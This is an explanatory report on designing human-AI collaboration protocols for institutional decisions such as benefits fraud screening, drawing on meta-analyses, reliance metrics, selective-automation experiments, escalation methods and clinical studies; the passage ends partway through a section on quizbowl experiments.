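# Designing human-AI collaboration protocols for institutional decision-making

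## What a human-AI collaboration protocol is and how to judge one

A human-AI collaboration protocol is a set of rules that determines whether, when and how a person and an AI system each contribute to a decision. Benefits agencies, courts, hospitals, banks and employers use AI systems to score, sort or make recommendations on cases that their staff once handled alone. Each institution has to settle, on purpose or by default, which cases the system handles, who judges first, what each party sees and who makes the final decision. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology, medicine and public administration study how these rules affect the decisions.

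The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs one such protocol for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit in Britain. Claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives, and DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25. A machine-learning model estimates the probability of fraud for each request it scores. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the public record of the tool, requests with a high score go to an employee, mixed with a randomly chosen control group. The employee does not see the score or know that the model made the referral. They review the evidence and approve or decline the request, and the claimant can appeal in the usual way. DWP states that a human makes every payment decision, but it also refers to requests "that are approved automatically", so humans seem to decide only the requests that the model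 or another fraud control has selected.

DWP could use the same model, with the same accuracy, at a different point in the process. It could show the score beside the file, so that the employee knows the model's rating while reading the evidence. It could ask for the employee's decision first and reveal the score afterwards. It could have employees judge every request without the score, and have a colleague review the cases where the model disagreed. It could also drop the model and return to its earlier practice of requiring a face-to-face appointment with every claimant before any advance.

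A protocol could also let the automated result settle the matter. South Africa came close to this with its Social Relief of Distress grant. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* that regulations of April 2022 in many cases treated the results of automated bank and database checks as definitive. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start of the scheme to 5.6 million in 2022. In January 2025 the High Court declared parts of the regulations unconstitutional, and the government appealed.

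### The choices a protocol contains

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) defines a protocol as an integrated set of rules about "how (and if) humans interact with AI supporting tools in decision tasks". A rule that keeps AI out of a task is therefore also a protocol, and the paper sorts protocols into five families, ranging from that kind of rule to full automation. The definition covers what kind of output the system gives, and when, for which tasks and by which staff it is used. An agency writing a protocol has to decide each of these, as well as whether to use AI at all.

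- Which cases the system handles, which go to people and which go to both. DWP's employees see the high scores and the control group.
- In what order the two judge. At DWP the model scores first, but its score never reaches the person.
- What each party sees. The employee might get a recommendation, a confidence level, an explanation or nothing at all, and the system may lack documents that the employee has.
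- Who decides, and what happens when the person and the system disagree.
- What goes on record.

Most of the measures below depend on the record, which agencies easily neglect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a protocol in which an accountant writes down an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100% before seeing the language model's output. The proposal leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or merely makes accountants stick to a mistaken first view. Either way, the firm has a record of what the accountant thought before seeing the output.

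Software engineers use "protocol" more narrowly, for a shared format in which programs exchange messages. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) is a draft standard of that kind that has not yet been deployed in real workflows. It covers task assignment, review, override, abstention, escalation, handoff, deliberation and audit, and this list is also a fair checklist for written rules.

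### Augmentation and synergy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two standards of success. Augmentation means the person does better with the AI than without it. Synergy means the two together do better than either does alone. Other researchers often call synergy "complementarity".

Suppose a benefits officer working alone is right on 80 cases in 100, an AI system on 85, and the officer with the system's advice on 83. The advice helps the officer get three more cases right, which is augmentation. But the agency would have got two more right by following the system every time, so there is no synergy.

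Augmentation is easy to achieve when the AI is the better judge. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person can then improve simply by always following the AI's advice, which raises the question of why the person is there, ethical and legal reasons aside. Institutions often have such reasons, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation. An agency in that position may reasonably accept 83 correct decisions in a hundred, provided it knows that leaving the decision to a human means two more errors per hundred cases than full automation would.

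A person and an AI working together can do worse or better than the more accurate of the two alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the pair 69%. With the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI, people classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. This is probably because, as Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize, people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own answer.

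The pattern held across the 106 experiments in their meta-analysis. On average, human-AI pairs beat unaided people by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. When the human was better alone, the pair beat the human by 0.46, and when the AI was better alone, the pair fell 0.54 short of the AI. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they tested much weaker AI systems than those now in use. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the algorithm's output, so the averages mostly describe that arrangement. If the pattern still holds, improvements in AI have increased the number of tasks where giving a human the final say lowers accuracy.

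### Counting over- and under-reliance

To find where the pair went wrong, the agency needs the officer's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer for each case, not just the totals of 80, 85 and 83. The table gives one split of 100 cases that fits those totals.

| Officer's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 70 | Both right from the start |
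| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Officer rightly held firm |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 7 | Officer rightly switched |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Both wrong throughout |

In the two other possible combinations, the officer abandons an answer that the AI agrees with. Neither occurs here, and Cabitza and colleagues treat both as negligible in practice.

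Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, especially when the person was right at first. Under-reliance means not following the AI when it is right and the person is wrong. In this example, the officer gets four cases wrong through over-reliance and eight through under-reliance. A manager who saw only the 17 errors might send the officer for training on the dangers of trusting AI, which would probably make the results worse.

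*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas that turn such counts into rates, using only the cases where the person's first answer and the AI's answer differ. Relative AI reliance is how often the officer switched to the AI's answer when the AI was right and they were wrong, which here is 7 / (7 + 8), or 47%. Relative self-reliance is how often the officer kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong, which here is 6 / (6 + 4), or 60%. The officer ended up right in 13 of the 25 disagreements (52%), but would have been right in 15 (60%) by following the AI every time.

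*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares the pair's performance with the best result obtainable from the information in the person's own prediction and the AI's recommendation together. This is a fairer benchmark than the 95 an officer would have reached by always picking the right answer when the two differed, which nobody can do without knowing the truth. If the officer has only the two answers to go on, and the AI is more often right whichever way they differ, the best the officer can do is follow the AI and score 85. Any synergy has to come from additional information, such as a document the AI lacked or a confidence level that tends to be higher when the answer is right.

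Researchers count over-reliance in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three schemes. Ten studies use an older scheme that considers only the AI's advice and the final answer. It also counts the five cases in the table's last row as over-reliance, which raises the total from four to nine. Another ten use the newer scheme behind the two rates above, which excludes those five cases. The remaining two use a scheme that labels a correct switch to the AI's answer "beneficial over-reliance". Anyone comparing over-reliance figures from two papers should first check which scheme each one uses. The newer rates also require the answer a person gave before seeing the AI's advice. Twenty of the 22 studies collected this first answer, but an agency that shows the advice with the file will not have it.

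Automation bias, an older term from aviation and healthcare, is the habit of relying on automated cues instead of searching and paying attention oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, uses the standard division into two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt, and an omission error is missing a problem because no prompt appeared. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a control group without software. This risk matters for any office where staff look mainly at flagged files, because they can take the absence of a flag as a sign that a file has no problems.

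A person or model is calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that 80% of the claims they make with 80% confidence are true. Calibration differs from accuracy, and a calibrated model can still be unhelpful. If 5% of requests were fraudulent, a model that gave every request a 5% chance of fraud would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which files to check. An officer facing a disagreement needs confidence levels that are calibrated and also vary from case to case.

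Besides accuracy, Cabitza and colleagues assess a protocol by how many human judgments it takes, how badly the work would suffer if the AI failed, how far staff defer to the AI, and whether staff lose their skill over time. The number of judgments is simple to work out. On the 100 cases above, an officer who judges each case once with the advice in view makes 100 judgments, while one who judges, sees the advice and judges again makes 200. If a second officer judges only the 25 disagreements, the two make 125 between them. Loss of skill is much harder to measure, and Cabitza and colleagues give only rough qualitative ratings for it.

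### What institutions add to a decision

The typical experiment has one person, one adviser and a known right answer. An institution decides many similar cases, and at DWP's volume each percentage point of error would affect 14,000 advances a year. A fault in a model also recurs on every similar file, whereas one officer's blind spot affects only that officer's files. But volume also makes such faults visible. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of a model that flags advance requests, found that the model flagged some age groups more often, although employees were less likely to refuse those groups' flagged requests. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although employees refused the two groups' flagged requests at equal rates. DWP kept using the model and said it would retrain it.

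Several people of different rank shape each outcome. The person who sets the high-risk threshold may affect more claimants than any caseworker does, and a supervisor or appeal body may later reverse the result. They all need to know the reasons for a score, and so does the claimant, who cannot contest a number alone. Laws on human oversight may also require officials to do more than sign off on the score. But agencies that investigate fraud want to keep their criteria secret. DWP is testing a second model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, and told reporters that some of the criteria must stay confidential, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

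Wrongly refusing a claimant and wrongly paying one rarely do equal harm. Suppose a wrongful refusal does five times the harm of a wrongful payment. If the AI alone makes 15 errors, 8 of them refusals, the harm comes to 47 units. If the human and AI together make 17 errors, only 4 of them refusals, it comes to 33, so the less accurate arrangement is better. Agencies and claimants also weigh the errors differently. US states face financial penalties when their food-stamp programmes make too many payment errors, and Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes them spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to scan applications. Checks also burden legitimate claimants. DWP puts the median delay for a legitimate claimant whom the model flags at one day. IBTimes UK reports that researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab found payment errors in only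 21% of the reviews in DWP's wider programme of claim reviews.

Finally, the right answer may become known only long after the decision, or never. DWP reports that its model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection, but it counts a referral as correct when an employee refused the payment. The figure therefore measures the model against employees' judgment, and nobody learns whether a refused claimant was honest (the problem of selective labels). Hiding the model's score from employees helps, because they then cannot simply copy it when they refuse a payment.

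In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Gonzalez and colleagues try to bring these concerns into one scheme. They divide a team's work into reasoning, memory and attention, and add a layer of coordination and governance. The AI checks consistency, retrieves precedents and scans all incoming cases. People set the goals, verify sources, handle ambiguous cases and sign off on consequential decisions, since a machine cannot bear responsibility. The paper proposes five design principles: defining goals and constraints, building shared records, settling in advance when staff should question or escalate an output, dividing the roles, and continuing training and evaluation. In its loan example, the AI scores the applications, while officers decide the borderline ones and tell applicants the result.

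The scheme is a useful checklist, but it adds no new data, and Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes. They are also more optimistic than their main source, the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They place the "sweet spot" for human-AI teams in classification, prediction and diagnosis under uncertainty, and cite the meta-analysis for the claim that gains are largest on complex, uncertain tasks. But the meta-analysis found that when people chose among fixed options, as they do in most benefits, loan and diagnostic decisions, human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.27 standard deviations.

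## Deciding which cases go to the AI, a person or both

An agency with a model and a staff can give each case to the model, to a person or to both. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues mostly measured the policy of giving cases to both. It found an average loss of 0.23 compared with the better of the two working alone, based on 370 comparisons in 74 papers.

The unit is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. It allows results such as the share of correct diagnoses and the error in a sales forecast to be compared on the same scale. A loss of 0.23 counts as small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average human-AI pair would score at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores when working alone.

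The result depended on the kind of task as well as on whether the person or the AI was the better judge alone. Combinations of the two did better at creating something, such as a text or an image, than at choosing among fixed options. The average gain on creation tasks was 0.19, but it came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Only three experiments decided in advance which parts of a task the AI would do and which the person would do. Their average gain was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether splitting tasks this way helps.

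Two later papers give reasons to doubt that the loss is inherent in combining people with AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022–23. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that most experiments gave people little chance to learn from their results. Human–AI combinations performed somewhat better in the experiments that gave feedback on outcomes.

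Most of the AI systems in those experiments were also simple predictive models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeat the analysis for generative AI. AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers, and the results update as new studies appear. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. This suggests that the smaller losses of 2022–23 were not the start of a trend.

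The second figure rests on much less evidence than the first, because only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI working alone. An agency needs that comparison to decide whether to keep a person in the decision. Combinations did better when the person and the AI divided the work, which fits the hint from the three older experiments. But Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may differ from the rest in other ways. They also checked the agents' work on samples of only 30 papers per stage.

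In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro warns that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have. The article recommends randomised comparisons of the person, the AI and the two together. An agency should run that test, but it can still miss the best policy if it compares only the three overall scores. Suppose an AI gets 85 of 100 cases right, including 58 of the 60 where its confidence is high and 27 of the other 40. A caseworker alone gets 80 right, including 50 of the same 60 and 30 of the 40. If the AI decides the 60 and the caseworker decides the 40, they get 88 right. This is synergy, because the total is higher than either would reach alone, even though no case is reviewed by both.

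### A rule for each case

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) offers a method for finding this split in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a statement is true or a claim is fraudulent. The AI gives each case a calibrated probability x that the answer is yes. If the AI decides alone, it answers yes when x is above 0.5 and no when x is below 0.5, so its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. It is right 80% of the time when x is 0.8 or 0.2, and 50% of the time when x is 0.5.

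The agency then needs to estimate V(x), the paper's term for how often people are right when they see the case together with the AI's probability x. To do this, it shows people the AI's probability on a sample of cases with known answers and plots their accuracy against x. Where V(x) is lower than max{x, 1 − x}, the AI should decide alone, and where it is higher, a person should decide. V(x) already reflects people's knowledge, their biases and how much effort they put in after seeing a confident prediction, so the agency can apply the rule without a theory of any of these.

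For example, the paper's estimates for a fact-checking task divide the statements into three groups, based on the probability the AI assigns to each being true.

| AI's probability | Group average | People's predicted accuracy when shown the average | AI's accuracy alone | Better decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.76 | AI |
| 0.40 to 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 | Person |
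| Above 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | AI |

In the first group, the AI answers "false" every time and is right on 76% of statements. People who know that the probability is 0.24 could match this by answering "false" every time, but they are right on only 73%. In the middle group, people are right 7 percentage points more often than the AI would be if it always answered "true". The cut-offs are 0.33 and 0.69 when calculated from the full curve instead of three groups.

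The cut-offs depend on the people as much as on the AI. Suppose trained caseworkers, who can ring the claimant and ask for documents, were right 85% of the time whatever probability the AI showed them. The AI should then decide only the cases with a probability below 0.15 or above 0.85. An agency therefore cannot copy another agency's cut-offs, even if it buys the same model.

The method works with any measure of success, not only accuracy, provided that the measure depends on x in the same stable way. If wrongly refusing a claimant does five times the harm of wrongly paying one, an automatic refusal at fraud probability x does expected harm of 5 × (1 − x), and an automatic payment does x. The two are equal at about 0.83. At 0.7, which sounds like a strong suspicion, paying automatically does less than half the expected harm of refusing. Under this measure, the AI alone would do most harm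 in cases around 0.83, so a person has most to add there and less at 0.5.

The shape of V(x) also determines what people should see on the cases they keep. An agency can show the exact probability for each case, or it can group cases and show only their average probability. If V(x) is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, grouping loses accuracy, which favours full disclosure. With equal numbers of statements at 0.24 and 0.81, people who see the exact probabilities are right on 73% and 79% respectively, or 76% on average. People who see only the average, 0.525, would be right on about 63%, which is their accuracy in the middle of the curve.

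The curve does not have to be convex. If people stop making an effort whenever they see a confident prediction, the curve can dip at its ends. Hiding some of the AI's information can then raise accuracy, as some earlier experiments found.

Apart from saving people's time, automating a decision helps only if people fail to use the AI's information properly. A perfectly rational person would follow the AI unless they had good reason not to, so they would always do at least as well as the AI alone, and V(x) would never drop below max{x, 1 − x}.

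### The fact-checking experiment

In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested the method in two stages. Participants in the United States judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and learned the right answer after each statement. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities against the known answers.

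In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability. They were right on 73.5%, and the AI alone would have been right on 73.3%. The participants were less accurate than the AI when its probability was near 0 or 1 and more accurate when it was near 0.5. At exactly 0.5, they were right 62% of the time. A manager who compared only the overall figures would miss this difference and conclude that it hardly matters who decides.

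The researchers used the first stage to design five policies and predict how accurate each would be. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each policy. The last column counts automated statements as taking no human time.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI below 0.33 and above 0.69, people the rest | Exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
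| AI below 0.40 and above 0.67, people the rest | Only the group's average, 0.57 | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| People | One of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| People | Exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |

Selective automation with disclosure was 2.6 points more accurate than having people judge every statement with the AI's probability shown, and it took less than half as much of their time. It was also 1.6 points more accurate than full automation. Most of that gain came from people's own judgment of the uncertain statements, since showing them the AI's probability on those statements added only 0.2 points, which is well within the range of chance. An agency that can automate the confident cases could withhold the AI's probability on the rest and lose almost no accuracy.

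The AI's information mattered much more when people had to decide every case, raising their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. Three signals, which an agency could present as red, yellow and green, worked as well as exact probabilities, so a simple display may be enough where the law rules out automation. In this task, though, people deciding every case with the AI's help were still about a percentage point less accurate than the AI alone.

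Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best statistical rule for combining a participant's stated probability with the AI's would be 75.3% accurate, against 74.9% for selective automation. A more elaborate exchange between the person and the AI might achieve more, but they did not test one.

The participants were amateurs, which limits what an agency can learn from the accuracy figures. Without the AI's probability, they scored only a few points above the 65% they would have got by answering "true" every time. The order of the policies is more interesting than the accuracy levels, because the researchers had predicted it before the second stage. The researchers also avoided a mistake in older methods, which computer scientists call algorithmic triage. Those methods measure how well people do unaided on each kind of case and assume they will do equally well under any policy. For the two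 outer groups in the three-signal policy, that assumption would have led to predictions of 61% and 74%. The participants reached 73% and 78% because they used the information in the signal.

### Why people lost on the confident cases

People who see an AI's probability and still do worse than the AI must be giving it too little weight relative to their own information. They may distrust the AI or be overconfident in their own knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues found that overconfidence was the main reason. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true.

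To separate the two causes, the researchers estimated how participants combined their own evidence with the AI's and compared the result with Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to combine them. Removing only the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2, while removing only the neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. The exact split is less certain than the accuracy figures because this analysis was not part of the registered plan and assumes that all participants combine information in the same way.

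It also may not hold for professionals. An earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and other colleagues found the opposite. The radiologists assessed their own evidence roughly correctly but gave the AI too little weight. An agency should find out which problem its staff have before trying to correct it. Overconfident staff might benefit from feedback on their own record, but staff who distrust the AI would benefit more from evidence of its accuracy.

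If people discount the AI's probabilities, the system could exaggerate them, for example by displaying 1.0 instead of 0.8. By the paper's calculation, accuracy would be 74.7% if people never adjusted to the exaggeration and 73.3% once they learned what the displayed numbers meant. The 73.3% is slightly worse than the accuracy from showing the AI's original probabilities from the start, because the exaggerated numbers carry less information.

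Participants also put in less effort. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 1 than when it was 0.5, and they looked things up less often than people who saw no AI assessment. The accuracy of their own information fell only modestly, by 2.7 points, on statements that the AI rated as probably false (below 0.25), and it barely changed on the others. Much of the time they saved apparently would not have improved their answers.

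### Where the assumptions gave way

The method needs calibrated probabilities. An agency can correct a model's calibration only if it has past cases with known answers. Selective labels make this hard in benefits work, because a model that predicts whether staff will refuse a claim may be perfectly calibrated for refusals and still be wrong about fraud.

The stronger assumption is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how it is worded or the mix of cases behind it. For example, people who see 0.7 must be equally accurate whether every case behind that number has a probability of 0.7, or half have 0.5 and half have 0.9. This is reasonable if people and the AI have separate evidence, but doubtful if both read the same file and have trouble with the same passages.

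This assumption failed in one part of the experiment. People who saw no AI information judged 68.9% of statements correctly, compared with the 67.3% implied by the first stage. This is probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also somewhat easier for people, so the average over easy and hard statements is higher than the curve predicts. The error was 1.6 percentage points and did not change the ranking of the policies. It might be larger for office files, because a complete and consistent file is easy for both people and the AI.

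Accuracy with full disclosure also fell between the stages, from 73.5% to 72.3%, although the policy was the same. The second group worked a little faster and judged more statements, so the drop does not count against the assumption. But if accuracy under the same policy can differ by 1.2 points between two similar groups, an agency should not expect a predicted gain of one point to hold for its own staff.

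### What a stronger AI changes

GPT-4o was a leading model in mid-2024. Because V(x) describes the people, Agarwal and colleagues could reuse their estimate of it with probabilities from a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which they did for 5,000 of the statements. With web access, Sol alone was right on 86.4%, and the best mix of automation and human judgment would reach 86.7%.

With Sol, 13.9% of the statements would still go to people, compared with 45.5% with GPT-4o. Most of these are near the edges of the human range, where a person does only slightly better than the AI. Showing people Sol's probability and letting them decide everything would reach 83.0%, 3.4 points below full automation. With GPT-4o, the same people under the same policy did slightly better than full automation on these statements.

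No participant worked with Sol. The estimate assumes that people would treat a 0.9 from Sol as they treated a 0.9 from GPT-4o, and a model's reputation might well affect that. The answer key is also imperfect. A check of 20 of Sol's supposed errors found that 12 involved wrong or ambiguous labels. The task suits an AI with web access unusually well, since the answers are on Wikipedia, whereas a caseworker who has met the claimant knows things that no search will find. An agency with such caseworkers should expect a larger human share than 13.9%, but it has to measure their V(x) to know.

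### Escalation rules that learn

Agarwal and colleagues set the cut-offs once, from data collected beforehand. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes CARE, a system that adjusts its cut-offs as people answer the cases that reach them. The agency chooses a maximum error rate, such as 5%, and CARE is designed to stay below it with as few human judgments as possible.

CARE first uses past human answers to correct the AI's prediction. It assumes that the AI makes similar mistakes on similar cases, so when a person corrects one case, the estimates for others like it also change. It then sets a threshold for how confident the corrected prediction must be, using past human answers that were not used to train the model being checked. It weights these answers because the cases people saw were not a random selection. A case that misses the threshold goes to a person, whose answer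 is final. CARE also sends people some cases solely because their answers would be very informative.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong final decision stays below the chosen limit at every step, whichever AI model the agency uses. They tested CARE on collision risk in driving, hate speech, unsafe tool use by robots and workplace hazards. It needed 25–81% fewer human judgments than the methods they compared it with. On the workplace videos, with a 5% limit, it sent 21.7% of cases to a person, while a fixed threshold on the AI's original confidence sent 57.1%. On hate speech, CARE needed fewer human judgments with all eight AI models they tried, including one that was wrong almost 45% of the time.

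The proof assumes that the human is always right, and the tests used the benchmarks' own labels in place of answers from real people. If 21.7% of cases go to people and they get a fifth of those wrong, they add more than 4 percentage points of error, which would raise a 5% error rate to more than 9%. In the fact-checking experiment, people got over a third of the uncertain statements wrong. CARE would also learn from such mistakes and repeat them in similar cases. It therefore suits work where careful human review settles the matter, but is poorly suited to fraud or credit decisions unless someone checks the reviewers.

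The limit also applies only to the average, so an overall error rate of 5% could mean 15% for a tenth of claimants and under 4% for everyone else. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier research found fixed escalation thresholds can widen such gaps. In the driving data, CARE's average error stayed below 5% in all six types of scene, but the proof does not guarantee this. The proof also assumes that new cases come from the same stream as old ones, which would no longer hold after a change in benefit rules or the appearance of a new kind of fraud.

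### When both judge the same case

Giving a case to both parties pays off only if they settle their disagreements well. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into exact conditions. A person and an AI each answer yes or no. When they agree, the final decision follows them, and when they differ, it follows one or the other. Synergy then requires two things, and together they guarantee it:

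- When the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than wrong.
- When it sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than wrong.

The benefits officer who scores 80 alone and 83 with an AI that scores 85 shows why. The officer kept their own answer in 14 of their disagreements and was right in 6 and wrong in 8, which puts the pair 2 cases behind the AI. In the other 11, the officer switched to the AI's answer, which was right in 7 and wrong in 4, and this puts the pair 3 cases ahead of the officer alone. The first condition fails, so there is augmentation but no synergy. The agency has to check only the first condition when the AI is more accurate, as here, and only the second when the person is.

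Among cases with the same AI probability, the first condition is equivalent to the automation rule of Agarwal and colleagues. People do worse than the AI at that probability exactly when they are wrong more often than right in the cases where they stick to an answer that differs from the AI's. An agency that records first answers can therefore run this check at each probability level and see where it should stop asking for a second opinion.

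Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical studies, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided. The last column counts the disagreements in which the clinicians kept their own answer.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Held firm rightly / wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 |
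| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 |

Synergy appeared in the last three studies, and in each of them the clinicians alone were at least slightly better than the AI, the same pattern as in the 2024 meta-analysis. The large gain on spinal X-rays comes from a study of seven orthopaedists and only 12 images. Unusually, the clinicians in that study abandoned an answer the AI agreed with in 26 of 288 judgments. Cabitza and colleagues had earlier treated such changes as negligible. The paper extends its conditions to cover them by requiring that the gains from settling disagreements outweigh the losses from abandoning right answers that the clinician and the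 AI had both given.

The paper's counts suggest that in the four failures, the clinicians lost accuracy by keeping their own wrong answers, much as the fact-checkers did. They switched only 16–41% of the time when the AI had been right and they had been wrong, but kept their answer 85–91% of the time when they had been right and the AI wrong. The paper instead explains the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people defer and stop correcting it. Urging the clinicians to challenge the AI more would probably have made the results worse.

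All seven studies asked for the clinician's answer first, which may make people more attached to it, and five used a simulated AI. The studies cannot show what would happen if clinicians saw the advice immediately, or worked for years with a system that is usually right. Clinicians might well defer more then. The conditions do not depend on these study designs, since they depend only on the numbers of right and wrong answers. But they test a protocol already in use and require both first answers and the correct answer for every case, so they cannot help assign a new case.

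### Reasons to keep a person on confident cases

An agency may have to keep a person on cases that the AI would decide more accurately. The law may require it, and Agarwal and colleagues accept that society may prefer human decisions. In their experiment, keeping a person on these cases lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and took more than twice as much human time. The loss of accuracy would probably be larger with a stronger AI.

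If one kind of error does more harm than the other, that is itself a reason to send cases to a person. An agency could automate payments and send every possible refusal to an employee, however confident the model is. DWP appears to handle advances in much this way. This protects claimants if the employee can find information the model lacks. If the employee only rereads the data behind the score, the fact-checking results suggest that the review will add mistakes in both directions.

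People also have to review some of the cases the model is confident about, so that the agency can notice when the model goes wrong. If these cases are all automated, there are no human judgments to compare with the model's, and its accuracy on them can fall from 95% to 85% without anyone noticing. CARE deals with a related problem by collecting human answers that it does not need for the current decision, and DWP's random control group gives employees some requests that the model did not flag. Such answers are useful for checking the model only if the person has not seen its prediction.

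Staff who receive only the doubtful files may also lose their sense of what an ordinary one looks like, which would leave them poorly prepared to take over if the system failed. Campagner and colleagues argue for giving human judgment an active part even where the AI performs well. The evidence on this loss of skill is thin, and none of these studies followed people who handled only hard cases for a year. Vaccaro and colleagues say their newer analysis cannot show how working with AI affects skills over time, and the fact-checkers judged only eight statements under each policy.

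Unless the law requires it, none of these reasons makes it necessary for a person to decide every case the AI is confident about while seeing its answer. Having staff judge a random sample of these cases without seeing the answer would expose faults in the model and keep staff in practice. But claimants at risk of a wrongful refusal need a person with the time and authority to gather new evidence.

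## Letting people choose when to rely on the AI: evidence from games

An agency can also let its staff decide how to divide work between people and AI, which involves two kinds of choice. Delegation means letting the AI act on a case before anyone has seen its answer, such as when a caseworker turns on automatic replies for a batch of routine requests. Adoption means accepting an AI answer after seeing it, such as when the caseworker reads a drafted decision and signs it.

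Games are a convenient place to study how people choose when to rely on an AI. A quiz question has a known answer, so researchers can tell whether a player was right to trust the AI. Players want to win, which gives them a reason to think about when the AI helps. They also make the same choice dozens of times in an afternoon, so researchers can see whether they get better at it. Few offices offer such quick and certain feedback, which is one reason results from games may not carry over to them.

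### A quiz with AI teammates

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, measured delegation and adoption in the same people. They ran one in-person and one online tournament of quizbowl, an academic team quiz. The 23 players, who averaged 3.2 years of competitive experience, formed nine teams and played 24 matches. The paper reports 16 AI agents, which entrants in an open competition had built from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Each tournament offered eight AI teammates, and each teammate used separate programs for the two types of question.

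Teams drafted two AI teammates at a time, and in most rounds the lowest-scoring team chose first. They knew the AIs only by nicknames such as "Magicarp" and had no track records to consult, so they had to judge the AIs by watching them play. They judged fairly well. The rank correlation between how highly teams drafted an AI and how many points it earned was 0.76 in person and 0.57 online, although with eight AIs in each tournament, only the in-person correlation was statistically significant.

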